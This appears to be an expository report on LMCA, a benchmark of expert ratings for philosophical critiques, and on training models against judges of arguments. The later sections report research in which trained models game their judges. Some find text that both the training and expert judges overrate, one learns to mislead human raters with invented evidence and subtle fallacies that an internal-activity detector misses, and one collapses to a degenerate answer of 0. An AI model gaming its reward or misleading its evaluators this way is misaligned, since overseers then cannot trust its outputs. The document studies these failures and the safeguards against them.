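It isn't always clear how much context a rater should supply. One position text argues that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act can wrong only people whom it makes worse off. (A deaf child who would otherwise not have existed is not worse off.) Many people find this view plausible at first, but it has well-known problems. A rater who takes the critique at face value will give it a high score, while one who remembers these problems will give it a lower score. The team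 tried to balance the two approaches but wasn't always consistent.

Newcomb's problem is harder still. If a text assumes that people should take one box and a critique denies it, both without argument, raters have to decide who is right before they can give a strength score. Cooper and colleagues found that such cases caused much less disagreement among raters than differences of interpretation did, but note that other raters might have produced a different result.

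### One rater and one circle

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 paper and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the later version, so a model that does well on LMCA has largely learned to predict one person's ratings. Her colleagues' ratings are some evidence that she is an excellent judge. But Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner all work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and have spent many hours discussing what makes a critique good, so their ratings could agree because they share a blind spot.

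The paper also doesn't fully test its main thesis, that people agree more about arguments than about conclusions, because this requires measuring both kinds of agreement in the same people. It compares the raters' scores for critiques but gives no matching figures for how much they disagreed about the positions. Two friends who agree on most conclusions might agree on most critiques for that reason alone. A more convincing study would ask a Kantian, a utilitarian, a Catholic moral theologian and a libertarian how plausible they found the 19 positions, then have them rate the 52 test critiques. If their opinion of a position barely predicted their score for a critique of it, that would be good evidence for the thesis.

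The way Cooper double-checks her work creates another problem. In the main dataset, she rechecked the critiques on which she differed most from the strongest automated judges. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it misses those the automated judges also made. Such corrections bring the human ratings closer to the models' even if both are wrong about other critiques.

Many of the weak critiques are also easy to recognize. Critiques by language models are disproportionately bad, while long ones by the team are almost always good, at least in the team's own opinion. Although raters don't see the source, they can often tell when a language model wrote something, and they might mark it down for that. A model might learn the same shortcut. To see how much it could gain, suppose that model-written critiques made up half the dataset and averaged 0.2, that the others averaged 0.4, and that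 scores within each half had a standard deviation of 0.3. A program that did nothing except detect the author would then achieve a correlation of about 0.32, or 32 points on the leaderboard. (The half is roughly right for the 2025 version, but the other figures are invented.)

At least one model made the opposite mistake and overrated bad critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked at critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower. Before extra training, Qwen 3.6-27B gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. Fluent, confident prose may have raised its scores. The selection process could also explain some of the gap between the two rates, because the team had deliberately kept some bad critiques that automated judges scored highly. Further training on the expert ratings removed these errors in the test, and most of the improvement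 remained when the critiques were reworded. This makes it less likely that the model had only memorized a style, but a reworded critique can keep other superficial features, such as its length.

### Crowds, debate judges and tutors

Researchers had collected ratings of arguments long before LMCA. Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych published an early dataset in 2016, and IBM followed with several around 2020 for Project Debater, a system that took part in live debates. They asked paid online workers to rate an argument for or against a claim, or to pick the better of two arguments. The arguments were only one or two sentences long, and each received a single kind of score. Cooper and colleagues regard these datasets as rather shallow and better suited to the AI systems of that time.

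A crowd needn't be less reliable than an expert. If *R* is the expected correlation between two people's ratings, the average of *k* people's ratings has a reliability of

$$\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

Suppose crowd workers agree so little that *R* is only 0.2. The average of ten workers' ratings would then have a reliability of 0.71, about the same as the 0.72 that a ceiling of 85 implies for LMCA's ratings. If each worker took one minute, the ten together would spend no more time than one expert.

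But the two ratings would measure different things. A crowd worker who reads two sentences reports a first impression of how convincing they are, and averaging ten such reports gives a precise estimate of that first impression. The failed critique of Aunt Dahlia seems convincing at first sight, so most of ten hurried readers might make the same mistake as Opus 4, and the average would then look reliable but be wrong.

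Judges of competitive debates resemble LMCA's raters more closely, because they hear a whole exchange and are used to setting their own opinions aside. LMCA includes 18 positions adapted from DebateBench, a collection of debate speeches with the judges' scores, and six from a similar collection of Catalan debates about surrogacy. But debate judges reward delivery and tactics as well as argument, and a speaker who has only seven minutes has good reason to prefer a quick point to a deep one.

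Universities depend on something like Cooper and colleagues' thesis whenever a tutor who rejects utilitarianism marks an essay defending it. The tutor gives a single mark for reading, structure, originality and argument together. Two tutors can therefore give the same mark despite disagreeing about the central objection. They can also agree about the objection but give different marks because one cares more about prose. LMCA's separate scores make it easier to tell which has happened.

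### Philosophers with other standards

All of this assumes that raters want roughly the same things from an argument. LMCA's rubric fits analytic philosophy well, because raters are supposed to read both texts fairly literally, reward claims whose meaning a careful reader can determine, and ignore appeals to authority. A critique in the style of Jacques Derrida would probably get a low clarity score, and if that score is below 0.5, the scoring formula ignores the critique's strength, centrality and correctness. A model would then do well by agreeing that the critique was unclear. Derrida's admirers might answer that meaning can't be fixed in the way the rubric requires, and that the critique was meant to show this.

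The disagreement extends beyond style to what counts as a source of knowledge. Nyāya, a classical school of Indian philosophy, counts the word of a trustworthy speaker as a source in its own right, alongside perception and inference. Giving zero strength to every appeal to authority conflicts with that view. Still, Nyāya philosophers would recognize much of the rubric. The school's founding text, the *Nyāya Sūtra*, lists 22 ways to lose a debate, including contradicting one's own thesis, being unintelligible and repeating oneself.

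The rule that gives little credit for points a position's defenders already know also gives rival traditions some protection. Suppose a critic objects that a phenomenologist's account of how people experience time relies on describing experience from the inside, which no experiment could test. An analytic rater might consider this objection central and strong. But phenomenologists already know this about their method, so under the rubric the objection should earn little unless the critic explains why untestable descriptions are worthless. To apply the rule, a rater has to know what phenomenologists take for granted, and someone who has read only analytic philosophy often won't.

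A developer could recruit a separate panel for each tradition. Phenomenologists would rate phenomenologists' critiques of one another, and the scores might be as consistent as LMCA's. The method would work less well for critiques of one tradition by someone from another. Each panel would apply its own standards, and the few people trained in both traditions might disagree about which standards to use. Averaging the panels' scores would favour critiques that offend neither side, so it would be a poor way to find the best objection to a whole way of doing philosophy. Until there is better evidence that the ratings carry over to other traditions, it seems safest to treat LMCA as a measure of one tradition's standards as a small group applies them.

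### Whether good arguments settle questions

Cooper and colleagues also claim that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions. They point out that people typically look for arguments when making up their minds about a philosophical question. That is true, but people can agree about the quality of every objection and still reach different conclusions.

Suppose that one argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem moves a reader towards two-boxing by an amount *a*, measured in log-odds so that the effects add up, and that one argument for taking only box 2 moves the same reader the other way by *b*. Everyone agrees that the best critique of the two-boxing argument destroys 30% of its force, and that the best critique of the one-boxing argument destroys 60%. What remains in favour of two-boxing is

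$$0.7a - 0.4b$$

A reader who originally found the arguments equally powerful ends up favouring two-boxing by 0.3*a*. A reader who originally found the one-boxing argument twice as powerful ends up favouring one-boxing by 0.1*a*. The two readers agree about both critiques but disagree about *a* and *b*, the arguments' original strengths. LMCA's scores measure only the share of an argument's strength that a critique destroys, so they can't settle this disagreement.

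Agreement about critiques can still settle some questions. If a critique completely refutes an argument, as the better critique of Aunt Dahlia seems to, the argument's initial appeal no longer matters. General claims are especially easy to refute, since one good counterexample is enough. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples, similar to the stopped clock, that persuaded most philosophers that knowledge is more than justified true belief, including many who disagreed about what else it requires. This was progress, although it ruled out only one of many answers.

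Many disputes remain unresolved because both sides have arguments that are still somewhat convincing after criticism. By 2020, philosophers had been publishing objections and replies about Newcomb's problem for half a century. Most of those who knew the subject could probably have agreed on which objections were good, but they were still divided 39% to 31% between taking both boxes and taking only one.

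## Training a model against a judge of arguments

Emery Cooper needs about ten minutes to rate a critique. A modest training run might produce 100,000 critiques, which would take her more than eight years of full-time work to rate by hand. To train on her ratings, a developer therefore has to train a judge to predict them, then reward another model for writing critiques that the judge scores highly. The judge has to be much more reliable for this than for a benchmark, because the model being trained will move towards whatever the judge overrates.

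### A judge that answers with one digit

People usually get a rating from a language model by letting it reason at length several times and averaging the results. This takes a lot of compute, and the ratings vary between attempts. The reasoning is also hard to improve by imitation, because LMCA's experts gave many scores but few explanations. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* avoids these problems by asking Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized model, for a single digit from 0 to 9 with no reasoning beforehand. The rating is the average Σ *k p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability the model gives to digit *k*.

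Skipping the reasoning raised Qwen's ranking error slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108, and raised Opus 4.8's more, from 0.050 to 0.065.

Training the judge only to get the average right would leave a loophole. It could match an expert rating of 4 by giving half its probability to 0 and half to 8. The experimenters therefore used a bell curve around the expert's rating *m* as the target and trained the judge to reproduce the whole curve. In standard notation,

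$$q_k = \frac{e^{-(k-m)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{-(j-m)^2/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_k$$

where σ is the width of the curve. With *m* = 4 and a width of 1, chosen here for illustration, the target gives 40% to the digit 4, 24% each to 3 and 5, and about 5% each to 2 and 6. A judge torn between 0 and 8 would have an enormous loss. One that favoured 5 would lose only a little, which is sensible because the experts aren't certain of their ratings either.

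The experimenters split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained a judge on each training set for three passes. All five judges got better at judging critiques they hadn't seen, closing about half of the gap between the untrained Qwen and Opus 4.8. Three passes turned out to be too few, and the experimenters trained another judge on one of the splits for twelve passes.

| Judge | Ranking error in English | Ranking error in Mandarin |
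|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three passes | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve passes | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The experimenters set aside some critiques to monitor the twelve-pass judge's progress, so it learned from only 262, compared with 343 for the three-pass judge. One split isn't much evidence, but halving the error with so few ratings is impressive. Qwen could probably already recognize many of the flaws and mainly had to learn how much weight the experts give them.

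### What the judge learned to recognize

Most of the improvement came from how Qwen graded bad critiques. After training, it no longer gave top marks to any of the 100 worthless critiques in one test set. This raises its score a lot on a benchmark with many bad critiques. But a model trained against the judge would soon stop writing critiques that the judge recognizes as worthless. Its reward would then depend on whether the judge can tell a good critique from a slightly better one, and the experiment provides much less evidence about that.

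The improvement held when the experimenters reworded the critiques but was less clear when they translated them into Mandarin. In Mandarin, the three-pass judges did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits. The twelve-pass judge did nearly as well in Mandarin as in English, which suggests that too little training was part of the problem.

A translation removes most of what is distinctive about a writer's English but keeps the order of the points, the confident tone and the type of objection. If Cooper tends to like counterexamples, a judge could learn to reward anything that resembles a counterexample, in either language. Reinforcement learning would also favour any wording that deceived the judge, whereas the rewording wasn't designed to deceive it.

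### From judging arguments to writing them

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training a model against the judge as the natural next step. Nobody had done this when the paper appeared, and there seems to have been no published attempt since. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, meaning that a model might raise its score by exploiting flaws in the judge instead of reasoning better.

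Training a model against a judge of arguments would require reliable scores for critiques that no expert had rated. Cooper and colleagues have a method that could help. They give a model the rubric and the rated critiques of the same position text, then ask it to rate a new critique. They describe the resulting ratings as fairly accurate. The existing ratings probably help because they show, for example, how much weight the experts gave the trolley objection against a particular defence of utilitarianism. They would help less if training led the model to write critiques unlike any in the dataset.

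The closest experiment so far rewarded a model for arguing well about moral dilemmas. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that no action could fulfil both conflicting duties. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, for a total of 56 comparisons per dilemma. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that did better in these comparisons earned a higher reward.

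Gemma was a reasonable judge of short arguments that people had rated. When it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, it agreed with the human raters 78.5% of the time. But for pairs that people had rated about equally, it agreed only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Eight arguments by one model about one dilemma are probably often that close in quality.

| Test | Before training | After training |
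|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on a hard dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model used "must" and "should" much more often and made fewer concessions with "though" or "even if". It had become more decisive, but its moral judgment hadn't improved on these tests. The experiment used a small model as its own judge, with one training run per setting, and choosing the moral of a fable is a narrow test. A separate judge trained on expert ratings might produce better results. Still, the experiment doesn't support the hope that rewarding good arguments will automatically lead to better conclusions.

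### Checklists as rewards

Developers have had more success with rubric-based rewards in medicine and science. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong language model turn a reference answer to each question into a checklist of 7 to 20 items. Another model then graded responses against the checklist. In the simplest version, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

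where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies item *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*ⱼ is 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. The version that did best gave the grader the checklist but asked for a single overall mark. Compared with training on marks given without a checklist, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on difficult multiple-choice science questions. (These are relative improvements.)

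In a further test on medical questions, Gunjal and colleagues compared where the grader's guidance came from.

| What the grader had | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A checklist that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

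A checklist helped even without a reference answer, which is encouraging for philosophy. But using a reference answer added another four points, and on Newcomb's problem someone would have to choose that answer. If they chose a two-boxer's essay, the checklist might include "explains why taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more" as essential and "concludes that the player should take both boxes" as important. An excellent essay in favour of one-boxing would then lose marks for its conclusion.

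Using one general checklist for every question also worked poorly because it missed what mattered in each case. LMCA has one rubric for all its position texts, but this is probably less of a problem there because raters assess criteria such as centrality by looking at what the particular text claims.

Medicine resembles philosophy when a doctor has to weigh a patient's wishes against the risks of an operation, but not when a checklist item is about the correct dose of a drug. Scientific argument is closer to philosophy. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) describes a model with three billion parameters that, after training, did better than commercial systems on several scientific argument tasks. Some of these were argument mining, or finding the claims and evidence in a text, and people can usually agree about those much more easily than about whether the argument succeeds. Part of the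 reward depends on how long the reasoning is and how much of the context it covers, and a model can increase both without arguing better.

Developers can combine rubrics with verifiable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* mentions work in which using rubric rewards for open questions and verifiable rewards for closed ones did better than using either alone. In philosophy, a program might check quotations and formal validity while a judge assesses the rest.

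### Getting credit for things left unsaid

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the grader makes mistakes. They trained models with either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of three leading models check the results. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the checklist items the model had newly received credit for and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

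With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it didn't increase in either subject and stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader did best after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit for satisfying only part of an item, for a point the response implied but did not state, or for something that was merely on the right topic. The stronger grader made far fewer mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. All three kinds could also occur in grading philosophy. For example, an item might require an essay to explain why one-boxers reject the dominance argument, and a careless grader could give full credit to an essay that says only that they reject it.

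Mahmoud and colleagues also found that, even with better grading, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's responses covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. Training against a rubric that doesn't penalize bad analogies might similarly produce essays full of them.

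### Why a good judge can be a bad reward

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score *J* for a response *y* as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

where *r*_true is the response's real quality, *B* is the judge's bias in its favour and ε is random noise. A benchmark measures how large the errors are on a fixed set of responses. During training, the set of responses changes, and those with a large *B* become more common along with those that are really good.

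Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's critiques contains a trick, and that the judge gives these worthless critiques a score of 1.0 and all others 0.4. A benchmark of a thousand of the model's critiques would contain about one with the trick, so the judge could still get an excellent score on it. The formula for the best possible trained model, given in the discussion of reward models, implies that the trick would appear in 29% of critiques after training with β = 0.1, and in 99% with β = 0.05.

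Experiments confirm that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well it works as a reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to predict the scores of a more capable model, which stood in for the human experts. Like the LMCA judge, these judges gave a score from 0 to 9, and the reward was the average over the digits. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others didn't. After training, the two types were much closer in how well they agreed with the expert model on a fixed test.

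When used as rewards, judges that didn't reason soon led to reward hacking, in which the training score went up while the expert model's score went down. Judges that reasoned led to outputs that the expert model scored very highly, but the trained models had achieved this by finding a pattern of text that the expert model overrated too. One of these models, with only eight billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark because the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, also overrated its outputs.

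This is a problem for the LMCA judge, which gives its digit without reasoning. Adding reasoning wouldn't be easy, because Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning judges worked well only if they had learned from the expert model's reasoning, and LMCA's human experts mostly didn't write down their reasoning.

### How the true score rises and falls

Several years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how over-optimization usually progresses. The researchers, at OpenAI, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the large one scored their outputs as optimization continued.

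They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence that appears in the training formula. One way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The large model's score then followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants (this β isn't the penalty in the training formula). The score rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the curve was

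$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

which also rises and then falls, though more gradually.

If the reward were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with a higher reward would still improve the true score on average, just by less than expected. The fall in the true score therefore implies that the errors have some other pattern, such as a bias that grows as answers become more unusual.

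Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance. That threshold can't apply to every model, since Qwen learned a good deal from 262 rated critiques, helped by starting out far more capable than the GPT-3-era models of 2022.

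Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a given amount of data can achieve. In their simplified model, the quality of possible responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a developer has *M* comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average improvement can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

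where *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a particular prompt. A rough calculation for LMCA treats each of its 1,461 critiques as one comparison. With *p* = 1, the limit is 4.0σ, and it doesn't increase further once *K* is above 8. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise it only to 5.0σ. If *p* is 0.01, which is more realistic for a dataset that covers everything from voting theory to the philosophy of mind, the limit with the existing data is 2.6σ.

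So a shortage of ratings may be less of an obstacle than it seems, at least if the ratings cover the right subjects. But in both studies, the "true" score comes from a model that stands in for the raters, so neither study tests whether the raters are right, which also matters to a developer training on philosophy.

### Optimizing for plausibility

Wei Dai has warned against training AI systems to give answers that sound as plausible as possible to people. People who start out philosophically confused, he argues, can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take. He gives the analytic, continental and non-Western traditions as examples. Optimizing for plausibility would therefore provide little assurance of reaching the truth, and it would make it harder to tell whether a system was competent at philosophy at all. (He added that he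 wasn't totally sure, because he is confused about the nature of philosophy himself.)

Someone replied that there may be no real alternative. A model that imitates human philosophers, or has to pass tests that people consider reasonable, is already producing what people find plausible to some extent. Philosophers also choose between their own ideas by asking how good each one seems. The same person suggested that the danger might come mainly from a difference in ability between whoever produces the ideas and whoever judges them. A philosopher thinking alone is equally good at both, or at least has nobody cleverer trying to convince her.

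Wei Dai proposed training the system by a method that doesn't aim directly at plausibility, but that we have independent reason to expect will make it good at philosophy. We would then use plausibility only to test for mistakes. This seems right, because plausibility is more informative when nobody has optimized for it, just as an exam is more informative when the students haven't seen the questions. But the proposal depends on finding such a method, and it isn't clear what that would be.

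An LMCA rating is better than a first impression because the experts take their time and look for mistakes, but it still records how convincing a critique seems to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what training on such judgments can do when there is a known right answer. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards meant to predict human approval. They then asked people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

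Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. When the reward was based on ratings of similar arguments, people's acceptance of wrong answers to the reading questions rose from 41% before training to 65% afterwards. Although nobody had told it to mislead anyone, the model had learned to pick out favourable evidence or invent it, and to construct consistent arguments that contained subtle fallacies.

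These were small models from 2023, and people given more than three minutes would have caught more of the mistakes. LMCA's experts are also trained to look for subtle fallacies. But models have improved a lot since 2023, while experts still have to find the mistakes by reading.

### How anyone would notice

Wen and colleagues had an answer key, so they could count the wrong answers that people accepted. Without one, a philosopher who changes her mind about Newcomb's problem after reading a model's essay can't easily tell whether she has learned something or been misled. Asking her how convincing the essay was wouldn't show which had happened.

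A developer could compare the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from a different model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps. A constant bias in the stronger judge would shift all its scores equally, so it couldn't make them fall while the training judge's scores rose. A growing gap is therefore a warning even if neither judge is always right. Finding no gap is less reassuring, because the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment deceived the stronger judge as well.

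Arguments with known flaws would provide a more independent test. The developer could ask the model to criticize the argument about Aunt Dahlia, along with new arguments that contain a deliberate equivocation, and check whether it finds the flaw. The developer could also include a few arguments that are sound beyond reasonable dispute. If the judge gave 0.9 to the model's critique of one of these, either the judge would have made a serious mistake or the argument would have a serious flaw after all. Failing these tests would be strong evidence of a problem, but a model could pass them all and still argue misleadingly about questions whose answers nobody knows.

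Another warning sign would be a model getting better at impressing the judge but worse at rating other people's arguments. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) already uses LMCA to compare models' ratings before and after a different kind of training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma. After it learned to argue more decisively, it failed to give a consistent verdict on 47% of the pairs of human-written arguments, up from 34%. When it did give a consistent verdict, it was about as accurate as before.

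Examining a model's internal activity might not reveal that it is misleading. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses this activity. It had been almost perfect at catching models deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on the misleading models in their study.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before the true score falls, which requires knowing when it will fall. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a judge. They have the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In their four training runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. In philosophy, researchers could use this signal to tell when a model had learned all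 it would from a rubric, but they would need another way to tell whether the rubric was good.

Developers can also make the reward harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts and mentions using several reward models together. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some checklist items at each training step, so the list the model optimizes for keeps changing. An ensemble of judges helps if their mistakes differ. Five judges all trained on Emery Cooper's ratings would probably share many of her mistakes, as well as some from their common base model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) adds an opponent that can point out flaws before the judge decides.

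The most promising option for philosophy is probably to keep updating the judge. *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* reports better results when the judge learns from responses by the model it is going to train. With LMCA, the experts could rate 200 of the model's latest critiques after each stage of training, including some that the judge had scored suspiciously highly, and the judge could be corrected with these ratings before the next stage. At ten minutes per critique, this would take about 33 hours per stage, which is manageable for a small team. The new ratings would correct the judge on tricks that the experts recognize, but would teach it to reward any trick that also worked on the experts.

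## Consistency as a substitute for truth

Experts who keep correcting a judge will also teach it their blind spots. A developer could avoid this by leaving out the experts and rewarding a model for consistency, which a program can check without reference answers.

Researchers use the word "self-consistency" for two properties, and a model can have one without the other. Sample agreement is how often a model gives the same answer to a repeated question. Logical coherence is whether its answers to different but related questions can all be true at once. Suppose a model always answers "take both" to Newcomb's problem, but always answers "take only one" when the boxes in the story are replaced with envelopes. Its sample agreement is perfect, but its answers to the two versions contradict each other.

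### Rewarding the commonest answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement among a model's responses as a training reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and a program extracts their final answers and finds the most common one. Responses that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The model then trains on 32 of the responses and moves on to the next question.

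The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this training. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
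| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Condorcet's jury theorem partly explains why training a model on its own most common answers can improve it. If a model is right more often than not, a majority vote among its answers is right even more often. But the theorem can't fully explain the improvement, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer on AIME was initially right only 37% of the time, and training still tripled the model's score.

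Zuo and colleagues found that even then, 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose a model answers the question about the divisors of 360 twenty times. Four responses give 18, two give the correct answer, 24, and the other fourteen each give a different wrong number. The vote picks 18, so the four responses that gave 18 are wrongly rewarded and the two that gave 24 wrongly get 0. The other fourteen get 0, as they would with an answer key, so 70% of the rewards are correct even though the vote is wrong.

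This depends on wrong answers being scattered. On Newcomb's problem there are essentially two answers, and if the commoner one is wrong, every single reward is wrong too. The weak results on GPQA may have a similar cause, since its questions offer four options and wrong answers will often coincide. (Zuo and colleagues themselves mostly blame failures on unsuitable settings and on models that know too little about the subject.)

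### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found another reason why wrong votes do so little harm in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on batches of 256 problems and tested it on problems it hadn't trained on. At the start, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

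Their explanation is that every problem in a batch adjusts the same internal numbers, so any one problem has very little influence on the model's later answer to it. If the vote is wrong on 80 problems for 80 unrelated reasons, the adjustments point in different directions and mostly cancel. The adjustments from correct votes have something in common, so they add up.

They tested this by corrupting correct rewards in two ways and comparing the direction of the resulting update with the direction of the update from an answer key. In this comparison, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

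| Share of rewards corrupted | At random | By a shared rule based on length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If mistakes in the training signal are random, the model still learns in the right direction, though more slowly, but if the same number of mistakes all favour one kind of response, it soon learns the wrong thing. Even in mathematics, voting did not fully replace an answer key. On MATH-500, the share of problems with a correct majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers.

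Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where errors are shared, as with widely held misconceptions. Philosophical errors are probably shared too. If one-boxers are right, a model that trusts dominance reasoning too much will go wrong on Newcomb's problem, on a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and on dozens of variations on them. Certain positions in the philosophy of mind and religion also tend to be held together. A batch of philosophical questions would therefore resemble the random column of the table less than a batch of geometry problems does.

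### How the training collapses

Training on votes usually raises a model's accuracy at first and later lowers it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with votes and once with true answers. At first, the model trained on votes did at least as well as the other on three competition benchmarks. Later, its voting reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied the temperature, the batch size, the number of responses and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the same thing happened in nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems, before this happened.

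*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on votes, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer even when its reasoning was correct. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and then answered 0. All of its responses gave the same final answer, so all of them earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority voting led to sharp declines in Qwen2.5-3B and two Qwen3 models. Its own method, which also uses rephrased versions of the questions, remained stable.

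A philosophical counterpart of 0 is "It depends on what you mean by rational." This answer fits nearly any question about decisions, and a model that always ended with it would be perfectly consistent.

He and colleagues also trained the same model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence that has much the same effect as voting. In 22 cases the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred, whether or not it was right. In the other three, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong. They found the method safer on small sets of problems, where even training on wrong answers could improve the model's performance on other problems.

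### A question that divides a model 55 to 45

Suppose a model answers "both" to Newcomb's problem 55% of the time and "only box 2" the other 45%, and nobody knows which answer is right. A majority vote over many samples would usually select "both", and training the model on the winning answer would tend to make it say "both" more often, whether or not that is correct.

With 65 responses (one more than Zuo and colleagues used, to avoid ties), "both" wins the vote about 79% of the time. With 1,001, it wins 99.9% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of error. A small sample may not reflect the model's underlying preference, which collecting more responses will fix. The underlying preference may also be wrong, in which case collecting more responses makes the wrong answer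 more likely to win. They conclude that this second error generally can't be detected without outside information.

The reward then enlarges the lead. Let *p* be the share of responses that give the majority answer, and let β be the penalty for moving away from the current model. He and colleagues show that if training went all the way to its optimum, the new share would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

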